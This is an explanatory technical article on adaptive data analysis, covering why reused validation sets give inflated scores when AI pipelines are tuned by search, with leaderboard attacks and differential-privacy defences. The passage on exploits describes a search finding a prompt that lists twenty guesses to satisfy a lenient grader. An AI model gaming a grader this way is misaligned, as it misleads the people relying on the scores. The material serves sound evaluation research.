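# Reusable holdouts and adaptive data analysis: keeping validation scores trustworthy when AI pipelines are tuned by search

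## Why does a reused held-out set stop being trustworthy?

Adaptive data analysis is a field of statistics and machine-learning theory. It deals with cases where people or programs repeatedly ask questions about the same dataset, choosing each question based on earlier answers. Answers obtained this way can be inaccurate for new data. The field's best-known product is the reusable holdout, a procedure that answers many such questions about a test set while keeping the answers accurate. The field grew out of worries about false discoveries in science and about machine-learning competitions. The same problem arises when a program tunes an AI system by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score.

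Suppose a company answers its customers' questions with a pipeline, an AI system made up of a language model, a prompt, a tool that fetches documents and the code that connects them. To measure the pipeline's accuracy, the company draws 500 questions at random from those its customers ask and writes a reference answer for each. It keeps these tasks out of all training, and they form its held-out set, or holdout. A correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. The starting version gets 350 right, or 70%. The company uses this 70% to estimate what it wants to know, the population score, which is the average score this version would get over the whole distribution of customer questions.

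An optimizer then changes the pipeline by rewording the prompt, fetching more documents or swapping the model. Each complete version is a candidate, and each request for feedback about a candidate is a query. The analyst is whoever or whatever chooses the queries, whether a person, an algorithm or an AI agent. Here it is the optimizer. The mechanism is the procedure that decides what answer each query gets. Most pipelines use the simplest one, which returns the exact average. The 500 tasks are the validation set because the search receives feedback from them while it runs. A final test set would be a second batch of tasks that the company scores once, after the search has ended.

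After 1,000 queries the best candidate stands at 77%. How many of those seven points would reach the customers?

### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose first that the company scores a single candidate, chosen before anyone looked at the tasks. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error. For n independent tasks with scores between 0 and 1,

P(|held-out score − population score| ≥ τ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nτ²),

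where τ is the allowed error. Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability β and solving gives τ = √(ln(2/β) / 2n). With n = 500 and β = 0.05, τ is 0.061, so the held-out score lies within 6.1 points of the population score with at least 95% confidence.

Small sets do much worse. With 24 tasks, the same formula gives 28 points. For example, in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompt versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples.

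Suppose the company writes down k candidates in advance and scores them all. The union bound limits the chance of at least one of several bad events to the sum of their chances. The chance that any of the k scores misses by τ or more is therefore at most 2k·exp(−2nτ²), and the half-width becomes τ = √(ln(2k/β) / 2n). For 1,000 candidates and 500 tasks, that is 10.3 points. Because k enters only through its logarithm, going from one candidate to 1,000 adds only about four points to the half-width, which is why a holdout looks so reliable in theory.

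### The luck of the winner

The band of 10.3 points covers all 1,000 scores, but the highest is still a biased estimate. If all the candidates are equally good, the top one scored highest because the 500 tasks happened to suit it.

A normal approximation gives the size of this selection bias. A candidate with a population score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 points. The expected maximum of k independent normal errors is roughly √(2 ln k) standard errors. This formula somewhat overestimates the maximum, so the last column below uses more exact values.

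| Candidates fixed in advance (k) | 95% half-width for all k scores | Expected top score if every candidate is truly at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 70.0% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 73.2% |
| 100 | 9.1 points | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.3 points | 76.6% |

So we would expect the best of 1,000 worthless variations to score 76.6%, barely below the company's 77%. This calculation assumes independent errors, which overstates the bias for real pipelines, because variants of one pipeline tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If any two candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected bias halves, to about 3.3 points. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) describes the same pattern for statistical models, where the bias is negligible with few candidates but not as the pool grows.

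*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compares the gains of two real optimizers with the gains this kind of luck would produce. GEPA evolves prompts by having a language model reflect on failures, and SkillOpt edits a file of written instructions. On mathematics problems, both reported a validation gain of 6.0 points. SkillOpt had made 20 evaluations on 50 problems. In a simulation where no candidate was truly better, the median best-of-20 gain was 6.2 points, and SkillOpt's gain on the test problems was only 0.4. GEPA had fully evaluated only three candidates, on 100 problems. Its validation gain exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated gains, which was 4.9 points, and its gain on the test problems was 4.4.

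The same headline figure was noise in one run and mostly real in the other, and the number of tries and tasks was enough to tell which was which. Those counts are not always enough. With another model, SkillOpt's selection score on a question-answering benchmark rose by 15.6 points, but its test score fell by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues treat the √(2 ln k) formula as a rough diagnostic that leaves out, among other things, failed calls to the model.

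### Where the proof breaks

Everything so far assumed that the candidates were fixed before any of them were scored. That is true of grid search but not of most prompt optimizers. OPRO, one of the methods that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) surveys, has a language model propose new instructions based on the scores of previous ones. GEPA uses validation scores on individual tasks to choose which prompt to revise next.

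An AI agent can react even more broadly to a validation score. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent tuning a prompt for competition mathematics added subject-specific hints, and training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%. Validation accuracy, however, was 50.2%, below the baseline's 51.1%. The agent noted that such additions hurt and spent the rest of the run removing complexity. That was sensible, but it made every later candidate depend on a validation score. Queries that depend on earlier answers in this way are called adaptive.

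To see what this does to Hoeffding's bound, look at how the proof goes. Write Xᵢ for the candidate's score on task i and s for its population score. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(Σ(Xᵢ − s) ≥ nτ) ≤ exp(−λnτ) · E[exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − s))].

Because the Xᵢ are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n factors. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because each Xᵢ has mean s and lies between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = 4τ makes the whole bound exp(−2nτ²), and the same argument for errors in the other direction gives the factor of 2. The proof relies on the sampling of the tasks for both the independence of the Xᵢ and their mean.

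Both steps fail after a single adaptive choice. Suppose the first query adds the instruction "answer in one short phrase", and the score rises from 70% to 72%. The search keeps the instruction and builds its second candidate on top of it. If the score had fallen, it would have built a different candidate. The second candidate therefore exists only if the 500 tasks favour short phrases, which may be partly luck. Given that it exists, the tasks are no longer a plain random draw from the customers' questions, because they lean towards questions where a short phrase works. The candidate's expected score on each task is now above s. The scores are also no longer independent of one another, because the choice depended on all 500 tasks together.

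Smith and Ullman (2025) explain in *Lecture 24* that statistical guarantees generally stop holding once the method and the sample are correlated. In a competition, according to Hardt (2015) in *The reusable holdout*, this happens when a team changes its model because of a holdout score it has seen.

To cover an adaptive search, the union bound has to run over every candidate the search might have submitted had the scores come out differently. A deterministic search that reacts only to whether the score went up has one possible first candidate, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 in all over 1,000 queries. The bound still holds for that many candidates, but its half-width is 83 points, which is too wide to be useful. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that adaptive choices in data analysis generally can exponentially increase the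 number of procedures an analyst would have run on other data. They call this the "garden of forking paths", a name they take from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

Without a valid proof, the scores may still be right, but they are no longer guaranteed to be, and the size of the error depends on what the analyst does. For k fixed classifiers and n held-out examples, Smith and Ullman give an error that grows at most like √(ln k / n), while an analyst who deliberately combines earlier answers in a boosting attack can make it grow like √(k/n). Adaptive overfitting is the difference between held-out score and population score caused by choosing candidates with feedback from that held-out set.

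Testing each candidate on fresh data would make the proof valid again, but 1,000 candidates with 500 new tasks each would require 500,000 tasks, and few companies would pay to label that many.

### Why resampling does not repair it

The bootstrap, a standard tool for measuring uncertainty, does not correct for the effect of the search. It redraws 500 tasks with replacement from the original 500, many times over, and measures how much the score varies. For the winning candidate at 77%, it would give a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 81%. If the candidate's population score is really 70%, the interval misses it. Every redrawn set comes from the same 500 tasks and so shares their bias, and the procedure makes no allowance for how the search found the winner.

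Cross-validation splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and rotates, so no model is tested on examples it was trained on. It doesn't stop a person or program from overfitting to the averaged result when using it to pick settings. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, attribute this overfitting to variance. Even an estimate that is right on average varies from sample to sample, and a search that optimizes it will favor settings that score well by chance. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier's settings on each by cross-validation. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps. They argue that the same can happen with any selection criterion computed from a finite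 sample, including bootstrap estimates.

Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, tested an extreme case. They gave 100 data points random labels, so that every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%, and picked the best of many classifiers by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one point at a time. The best of 10 scored 61.9% on average, the best of 1,000 scored 74.8%, and in a single run the best of a million scored 85.6%. If a million classifiers had guessed independently at random on 100 points, the best would have scored about 74%. Cross-validation inflated the score more than that, probably because its models share nearly all their training data and so tend to make errors together.

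Cross-validation does help if it is nested. Cawley and Talbot recommend rerunning the entire selection inside each fold and testing the winner on data the selection never used. This estimates how well the search procedure works, but it requires running the search several times. It suits an automatic optimizer better than a developer, who cannot forget what they learned from the first run.

### Origins of the problem

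Adaptivity was a problem in statistics long before prompt optimizers existed. In 1983 David Freedman simulated 100 rows of noise, with 50 predictor variables and an unrelated response. He fitted a regression, kept the variables that looked promising, and refitted on the same rows. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, reran the simulation with 1,000 repetitions instead of Freedman's 10, keeping the variables with a p-value below 0.25. After this one round of selection, the average p-value of the whole regression, the usual gauge of whether a result could be chance, fell from 0.50 to 0.011, low enough to make noise look like a real finding.

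In his 1997 paper *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, Andrew Ng studied how to choose among a large set of hypotheses when the validation data are noisy. He concluded that the hypothesis with the lowest validation error can be the wrong one to pick. He proposed an algorithm, LOOCVCV, that sometimes chooses one with a higher error. In the one domain he tested, it consistently did better than picking the hypothesis with the lowest error.

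The competition platform Kaggle later built the distinction between validation and final test into its rules. Entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. When the competition closes, a private leaderboard ranks them using labels on which they had received no feedback. Comparing the two leaderboards became a natural way to look for adaptive overfitting, but researchers disagree about how much it reveals. The founders of the theory of adaptive data analysis saw frequent evidence of significant overfitting, whereas Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

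The first general theory of adaptive data analysis appeared in November 2014 in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which was presented at a conference the following year. Earlier statistical repairs mostly handled one round of adaptivity, such as selecting variables and then testing them, and each suited a particular procedure. Dwork and colleagues allowed any number of rounds and placed no restriction on the analyst. They studied how many adaptively chosen averages can be estimated accurately from n samples. If the analyst sees exact sample averages, the number of samples must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of averages requested. If the answers come from a differentially private mechanism, whose output distribution barely changes when one data point is replaced, the number of samples need only grow polylogarithmically.

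### Three problems that resemble it

Ordinary overfitting happens in training, when a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on others. A held-out set is meant to detect this. In adaptive overfitting, the held-out set itself is no longer independent of the system being evaluated. The web page *Clever Methods of Overfitting* lists the two separately, as "traditional overfitting" and "parameter tweak overfitting". Both can occur in one system. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) reports a language model that revised a machine-learning workflow for 20 steps, receiving the validation score as written feedback after each. The model tailored its revisions to the validation score, and the workflow became more brittle. The paper calls this "meta-overfitting" to distinguish it from the overfitting that can occur when the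 workflow trains its own model.

Leakage occurs when test material gets into the training data. A model trained on the company's 500 questions, or on close copies, has what Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention* calls a memorization advantage. Its score is already too high the first time it is tested, so limiting feedback can't correct it. Newly written questions would expose both leakage and adaptive overfitting.

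Testing on new questions would not expose an exploit, which is a way of raising the score without doing the task. Suppose the company's grader accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, and the search finds a prompt that makes the model list twenty guesses. That prompt will score just as well on 500 new questions, because its population score has also gone up.

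## How far can adaptive feedback inflate a score?

An analyst who deliberately exploits the feedback can raise a score far beyond what the winner would gain by luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this, the boosting attack, named after a family of learning methods that combine many weak predictors into a strong one. The attack is a worst case because the analyst only wants a high score and makes no attempt at the task.

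### The boosting attack

Suppose the company's 500 tasks are yes/no questions whose right answers are as unpredictable as coin flips. Every candidate then has a population score of 50%. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k candidates that each answer every question at random.
2. Read the k scores.
3. Keep the candidates that scored at least 50% and discard the rest.
4. Build a final candidate that answers each question the way most of the kept candidates did, and submit it.

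The analyst doesn't need to see the questions, because a random candidate can be a program that turns the text of a question into yes or no by an arbitrary fixed rule. The analyst also never sees the right answer to any task and receives only k averages.

The case k = 500 shows why this works. A random candidate's score has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 2.24 points. About 250 candidates score above 50%, and under a normal approximation they average 0.8 standard errors above it, or 51.8%. Each of them is therefore right on a given validation task with probability 0.518. On a typical task, about 129.5 of the 250 vote for the right answer, 4.5 more than half. The number of right votes has a standard deviation of √250/2, or 7.9, so the majority is right unless the count falls more than 0.56 standard deviations below its mean. The final candidate therefore scores about 71% on the validation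 set, but it still guesses at random on new questions.

In general, the expected lead of the right answer is the number of kept candidates times the edge of each, so it grows as k/√n. The random scatter in the votes grows only as √k. The ratio of lead to scatter therefore grows as √(k/n), and the inflation is proportional to this ratio as long as the ratio is small.

Picking the best of 500 fixed guessers would give only about 56.8%, and the inflation from picking the best of k guessers grows only as √(log k/n), where n is the size of the holdout. The vote inflates the score more because it combines small chance advantages from hundreds of candidates, while the best single guesser benefits only from its own.

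The analyst can inflate the score further with the same feedback by inverting candidates that score below chance, since the opposite of a candidate that scores 48% scores 52%. Blum and Hardt drop such candidates, but Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, inverted them. On 1,000 labels, the attacker's score climbed from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% that the normal approximation gives. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, also weight each vote by how far the candidate's score was from chance, which beat the unweighted vote in their simulations. The table applies the normal approximation to 500 yes/no tasks.

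| Random submissions (k) | Best single candidate | Majority of the kept candidates | Weighted vote of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| 500 | 56.8% | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.2% | 78.8% | 92.1% |

Every candidate in the table has a population score of 50%.

Only the last query of the attack is adaptive. The analyst could have written down the 500 random candidates in advance, so the union bound covers them, and with 95% confidence all their scores lie within 10 points of 50%. The final candidate depends on those scores, and its own score is 21 points away from 50%, so one adaptive step is enough to exceed the bound if it uses many earlier answers.

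Blum and Hardt stated the √(k/n) rate without a full proof. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves it for k up to n. The proof applies to any mechanism whose answers stay within 1/(2√n) of the exact average, so errors this small do not prevent the inflation.

### Rounding and rate limits

Competition organisers customarily defended against score inflation by rounding the published scores and limiting how often a team could submit. Blum and Hardt called these "poorly understood heuristics" and tested rounding in a simulation. They generated 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to calculate public leaderboard scores. The attacker submitted random guesses for all 12,000 without knowing which ones counted. One version of the leaderboard rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001, as Kaggle did, and the other to the nearest 1/√4,000, or about 1.6 percentage points.

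With either rounding, the leaderboard reported an error lower than the attacker's true error. The final list did no better than guessing on the 8,000 labels not used for feedback. The Ladder, the mechanism Blum and Hardt propose instead, showed only a small bias under the same attack.

Coarse rounding helps little. If the company rounds to the nearest five points, a random candidate needs 52.5% to show up as better than chance, and only about 66 of the 500 reach it. Those 66 average 53.6%, and their majority vote is right on about 72% of the tasks, slightly more than without rounding, because the rounding has removed the candidates that carried the least information. Rounding to the nearest ten points does weaken the attack, to about 62%, but it would also hide a real improvement from 66% to 74%.

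Rounding hinders a cruder attack, which Feldman and colleagues call a linear scan, but does not stop it. The attacker changes its answer to one task at a time and watches whether the score rises. With exact scores, it learns all 500 yes/no answers in 501 queries. Each change moves the score by only 0.2 points, so rounding to five points hides most of them. But the attacker can take a list of answers that shows as 50% and change it, one answer at a time, into another that shows as 55%. The displayed score must jump somewhere along the way, and a binary search finds that point in about eight queries. Starting from the list just after the jump, changing a right answer to a wrong one makes the displayed score fall, while changing a wrong one to a right one does not, so each further query reveals one answer.

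Publishing only ranks has the same weakness. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts, A and B, on a leaderboard that ranks each account by its best submission. The attacker changes one answer in A's list of answers and submits the result from B. If B moves past A, the change was right, and the attacker then uses A to try to pass B in the same way. Repeating this eventually gives a perfect list.

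Adding random noise to the scores leaves no fixed boundary for a search to find. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralized the majority attack. With 50,000 tasks, that is 1.3 points, which could be acceptable in a competition. With the company's 500 tasks, it is 13 points, more than most of the differences the company wants to measure. Less noise gives partial protection. In an example by Smith and Ullman with 1,000 labels and 100 queries, adding some noise reduced the overestimate from about 10 points to about 6.

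Limiting submissions works more directly, but the effect is weak because inflation grows with the square root of k. Halving the number of random submissions from 500 to 250 lowers the attacker's score only from 71% to about 65.5%. A quota of five a day still allows 500 submissions in 100 days, and people with several accounts can multiply it. An optimizer that runs inside a company has no quota unless the company sets one.

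With either defence, the leaderboard and the attacker still share the same labels. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) therefore recommends ranking contestants only on test examples that never contributed to a reported score, as Kaggle's private leaderboard does. This protects the final ranking, but it doesn't protect a search that relies on validation scores along the way.

### What the attack assumes

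The attack requires a mechanism that scores any candidate, even one that answers at random, and returns scores accurate to roughly 1/√n. It also requires an analyst that remembers every score and combines the scored candidates. A prompt optimizer that rewrites instructions in plain language instead produces candidates that agree on most tasks, and it usually builds on one or a few of them at a time. The √(k/n) rate therefore doesn't predict how much ordinary tuning will inflate a score.

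Feldman and colleagues point out that their weighted vote is close to what boosting and other common ways of combining models produce. A team that builds an ensemble from its best-scoring submissions is doing a mild version of the same thing, probably without noticing.

The attack also assumes that each task has two possible answers and that the attacker has no idea which is right. Feldman and colleagues prove that when there are m equally likely answers, so that guessing scores 1/m, no attacker can gain more than the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

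The proof makes the union bound work again by counting the possible sequences of scores. An exact score on n tasks takes one of n + 1 values, so k queries can return at most (n + 1)ᵏ different sequences. Once the sequence is fixed, the attacker's final candidate no longer depends on the labels, and a standard tail bound limits the chance that it beats 1/m by a given margin. Summing this chance over all the sequences gives the result. The tail bound depends on m, the number of possible answers per task, because a guesser's score has a variance of about 1/(mn) when m is large, compared with 1/(4n) for yes/no tasks. An attacker can therefore gain less from chance when m is large.

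The voting attack of Feldman and colleagues did not reach this limit, which left open how fast the possible inflation falls as m grows. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) settled the question with a simpler attack. The attacker divides the tasks into k − 1 blocks. The first query gives answer 2 to every task, and each later query switches one more block to answer 1. If the score rises after a switch, answer 1 is correct more often than answer 2 in that block, so the final candidate uses answer 1 there. Otherwise it uses answer 2.

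With 500 tasks and 26 queries, a normal approximation gives an expected gain over guessing of about 9 percentage points for two possible answers, 6 for four and 4.5 for eight. The number of queries an attacker needs to reach a given inflation is proportional to m, the number of possible answers. Once the number of queries k exceeds roughly n/m, where n is the number of tasks, the k/n term dominates and each further query adds about one more right answer, up to logarithmic factors. The attacks that reach these limits fix all their queries in advance and use the scores only to choose the final candidate. More rounds of adaptivity would increase the inflation by at most logarithmic factors.

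### How many answers are really in play

A large number of possible answers protects a benchmark less than it might seem to, because a good model has already ruled most of them out. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy. They made 5,200 queries each time:

- Using the model's own probabilities for the 1,000 classes as a starting point, the attack gained 0.42 points.
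- Restricting it to the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points.
- Choosing only between the model's two likeliest classes on those images raised it to 3.0 points.

So n in the formula is better read as the number of tasks whose answer is still in doubt, and m as the number of plausible answers to each. A gain of three points from 5,200 deliberate queries is small, largely because the test set is large. The company has a hundredth as many tasks.

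The company's questions have countless possible answers, but a search over pipelines may only be choosing between a few. Suppose two versions both score 70%, and each is right on 50 tasks that the other gets wrong. A router that sends each question to one version or the other by an arbitrary rule turns those 100 tasks into yes/no tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) uses random routers of this kind against multi-task language-model benchmarks. If the analyst tries 500 random routers, keeps those that score at least 70% and takes their majority vote, the normal approximation gives about 90 right answers on the 100 disputed tasks. Together with the 300 tasks that both versions get right, that makes a validation score of 78%, although accuracy on customers' questions would still be 70%.

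## Why does limiting feedback keep scores valid?

The boosting attack, the linear scan and the random routers all get their information about the held-out tasks from the mechanism's replies. If those replies carry little information, the final candidate cannot depend much on which tasks were drawn. Two ways to make this precise are to count the possible replies and to limit how much any single task can influence them.

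### Counting the possible transcripts

A transcript is the full record of queries and answers in one search. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that scores stay valid when only a few transcripts are possible. If the replies allow at most 2ᵇ transcripts, then b bits are enough to write down everything the search learned, and b is called the description length of the feedback.

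The proof uses the same kind of union bound as Feldman and colleagues' result for tasks with many possible answers, but over transcripts. A search without randomness has exactly one final candidate per transcript, so anyone who knew the procedure could list all 2ᵇ of them before drawing the tasks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each gives

P(the final candidate's score misses by τ or more) ≤ 2ᵇ · 2·exp(−2nτ²).

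Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives τ = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / 2n). If the search uses random numbers that don't depend on the tasks, the argument works for each possible sequence of them.

Suppose the company lets its optimizer submit ten candidates in turn and tells it only whether each one beats the best so far. Ten yes/no replies can produce 1,024 different transcripts. With 500 tasks and 95% confidence, the half-width τ is 10.3 points, the same as for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, because 1,024 is so close to 1,000. If the company returned exact scores instead, each reply could take 501 values, and ten replies would amount to about 90 bits. τ would then be 25.7 points, even though the optimizer would still test only ten candidates.

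Each extra bit of feedback at most doubles the failure probability, and ln 2/(2τ²) more tasks offset this. For an error τ of 5 points, that is 139 tasks per bit. An exact score takes about nine bits, so each query would require more than 1,200 extra tasks, while 738 fresh tasks are enough to test a single candidate that accurately. The theorem therefore helps only when replies are short. Replies must also have a limited number of possible values, because if graders can award any fraction of a point, one exact average could encode the whole held-out set. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by rounding.

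The theorem covers any kind of error that is unlikely for each fixed transcript, not just errors in averages. For example, it covers a wrong estimate of the pipeline's median response time.

### Limiting the influence of each task

Under this count, a noisy score printed to ten decimal places costs 33 bits, even though most of its digits are pure noise. Differential privacy ignores the length of a reply and measures how much the reply depends on any one task. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two held-out sets S and S′ that differ in one task, and for every set E of possible transcripts,

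P(transcript from S is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(transcript from S′ is in E) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one task can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. A positive δ allows exceptions of small total probability. Computer scientists developed the definition to protect people whose records are in a database. The company isn't protecting personal records, but it can use the same property because a search can hardly tailor a candidate to a task if replacing that task would barely have changed the feedback the search received.

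Exact averages are never private in this sense. Replacing a task that the pipeline gets right with one that it gets wrong changes the number of right answers from 350 to 349, so a reply that was certain becomes impossible. Even a one-bit reply can fail to be private. If it reports whether the pipeline got task 17 right, it depends entirely on that task.

Two properties make the definition useful for adaptive searches. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without further access to the data, is just as private. Dwork and colleagues used this in their original paper to treat the mechanism and the analyst as a single private algorithm that takes in the held-out set and outputs the next query. They therefore needed no assumptions about how the analyst chooses queries, and the guarantee covers a language model as well as a statistician. The guarantee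 holds only if the analyst can access the tasks solely through the mechanism, so it doesn't cover an agent that can open the file of reference answers.

The other property is adaptive composition. If each of k replies is (ε, δ)-private whatever the earlier replies were, the whole transcript is (kε, kδ)-private. A sharper theorem says that for any δ′ > 0 the transcript is also (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private, with

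ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 1,000 replies with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 10, while the sharper formula gives 1.76 if δ′ is one in a million. The square root appears because some replies make S look likelier than S′ and others make it look less likely. Over many replies these effects partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. Learning theorists had already linked stability to accuracy on new data, but according to Dwork and colleagues, the earlier notions of stability lacked both properties and so could not cover a long adaptive search.

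### Adding noise to averages

A mechanism can make an average private by adding random noise to it. When scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of n tasks changes the average by at most 1/n, so the noise has to hide a change of that size.

The Laplace mechanism draws noise from the density exp(−|x|/s)/(2s), with scale s = 1/(nε). Shifting this density by 1/n changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(1/(ns)) = e^ε, so the mechanism meets the definition of privacy with δ = 0. For ε = 0.01, the scale is 20 points with 500 tasks and 0.2 points with 50,000, because each task has less effect on the score in a larger set.

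The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. The ratio between two shifted normal densities grows without limit in the tails, so this mechanism needs a positive δ. When it answers k queries, the whole transcript has an ε of roughly √(2k ln(1/δ)) / (nσ). Its advantage over the Laplace mechanism is that its noise has thinner tails, so the largest of k errors grows only as √(ln k) rather than ln k.

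### From the sample to the population

Noise makes each reply a worse description of the 500 tasks. The transfer theorem explains why it can still make the replies a better guide to customers' questions. Call a mechanism (α, β)-accurate on the sample if, with probability at least 1 − β, every reply lies within α of the exact held-out average. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, prove that if such a mechanism is also (ε, δ)-differentially private, then for any c, d > 0,

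P(some reply misses its population score by more than α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d) ≤ β/c + δ/d.

The theorem requires answers to be both accurate on the sample and private. Exact sample averages meet only the first condition. A mechanism that always returns "50%" is perfectly private, but its answers are useless because they ignore the data.

The proof uses a thought experiment in which the search runs to its end and produces a transcript π. We then discard the held-out set and draw a new one from the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of held-out sets given π. The new set and π have exactly the same joint distribution as the original set and π, so any statement about how often the replies match the held-out set is also true for the new set.

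In particular, the replies must still be accurate on the new set, even though the mechanism gave them before that set was drawn. This is possible only if each reply is close to the candidate's average score over the posterior. Suppose one reply is more than α + c above that average. If we count only the part of its excess over each redrawn set's score that is beyond α, the average is more than c. Each redrawn set contributes at most 1 to this average, so more than a fraction c of the redrawn sets must violate sample accuracy. Violations have a total probability of at most β, so such transcripts have a probability of at most β/c. The same reasoning covers replies that are too low. The argument so far does not use privacy.

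It remains to show that the posterior average is close to the population score, and this is where privacy comes in. Roth (2019), in *A New Analysis of "Adaptive Data Analysis"*, gives a short derivation for δ = 0. Pick one position in the held-out set and let x be a task that might occupy it. Bayes' rule gives

P(x | π) = P(x) · P(π | x) / P(π) ≤ e^ε · P(x).

The inequality holds because P(π) is an average over all the tasks that could occupy that position, and privacy ensures that changing the task there alters the probability of π by a factor of at most e^ε. The candidate's average score over the posterior is therefore at most e^ε times its population score, so it is too high by at most e^ε − 1, which is about ε when ε is small. The same argument applied to wrong answers shows that it can't be much too low either. A positive δ adds the 2d and δ/d terms.

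So each reply is close to the posterior average, which is close to the population score, and adding the two distances gives the theorem. Even someone who has read the whole transcript would expect the held-out tasks to look almost like a fresh draw. This holds for any candidate the search could build from the transcript, including a final one it never submitted.

Although c has to be small, dividing β by c weakens the guarantee only a little with Gaussian noise, because making β a thousand times smaller only slightly widens α. Earlier proofs of the same kind of theorem were harder. Dwork and colleagues worked with the moments of the held-out averages and did not get the best rate. Bassily and colleagues got it in 2016 using what they called a monitor argument, but with large constants, which Jung and colleagues then reduced substantially.

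### Why the number of tasks grows as √k

The Gaussian mechanism has two sources of error. The noise moves a reply by about σ, and the leftover dependence on the tasks adds about ε, which is proportional to √k/(nσ). More noise raises the first error and lowers the second. They balance at σ ≈ k^(1/4)/√n, where the total error is of the same order. Setting this equal to τ and solving for n gives n ≈ √k/τ², up to constants and logarithms.

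The boosting attack shows the same trade-off. With exact scores, the weighted vote inflates the final score in proportion to √(k/n). Adding noise of size σ, well above 1/√n, doesn't change the right answers' lead in the vote, but it makes the weights more random, so the inflation falls to about √k/(nσ).

| How the mechanism answers k queries | Typical error | Tasks needed for error τ |
|---|---|---|
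| Exact averages, queries fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | log k / τ² |
| Exact averages, adaptive queries | √(k/n) | k/τ² |
| A fresh batch of tasks for each query | √(k/n) | k/τ² |
| Gaussian noise, adaptive queries | k^(1/4)/√n | √k/τ² |

The table leaves out constants and, in the last three rows, logarithms. In the worst case, reusing one set with exact scores needs as many tasks, up to those factors, as drawing a fresh batch for every query. With noise, a hundred times as many queries need only ten times as many tasks. No computationally efficient mechanism can do fundamentally better against every analyst. The constants matter a great deal for small sets, and even without them, the formula for noisy scores gives an error of 25 points for 1,000 queries on 500 tasks.

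The polylogarithmic growth that Dwork and colleagues achieved requires much slower mechanisms, whose running time is proportional to the number of possible data points. That number is enormous when the data points are questions written in ordinary language.

When a search runs in a few large rounds, it is simpler to score each round on its own set of tasks. Suppose the optimizer submits 1,000 candidates in five batches and sees scores only between batches. The candidates in a batch then don't depend on the tasks that score them, so the ordinary union bound applies. To keep all 1,000 scores within 5 points of their true values with 95% confidence, each batch needs about 2,120 tasks, or 10,600 in total. Giving every candidate its own tasks would take more than two million. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, splitting the data worked best for an analysis with two rounds, while adding Gaussian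 noise reduced the error in one with 400 rounds. They also built AdaptFun, a tool that computes an upper bound on the number of rounds in an analysis program, so that analysts can choose a mechanism before running the program.

The √k rate also depends on the tasks being independent. At a fixed accuracy, this rate lets n independent tasks support about n² adaptive queries. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) study correlated data and allow only queries whose averages would be reliable if the analyst had fixed them in advance. Even then, any mechanism that only adds noise can fail after about n queries, however much noise it adds. In their construction, the dataset contains a small number of distinct items, each repeated many times. A company that made its 500 tasks by rewording 50 questions ten times each would have a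 similar problem, because hiding the influence of one task does not hide the influence of ten versions of the same question.

### Max-information

A real mechanism may combine both methods, for example by returning one noisy score and then several yes/no replies. Neither description length nor privacy covers this combination well. Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information as a common measure. The max-information between the held-out set S and the output Y is the smallest m such that, for all s and y,

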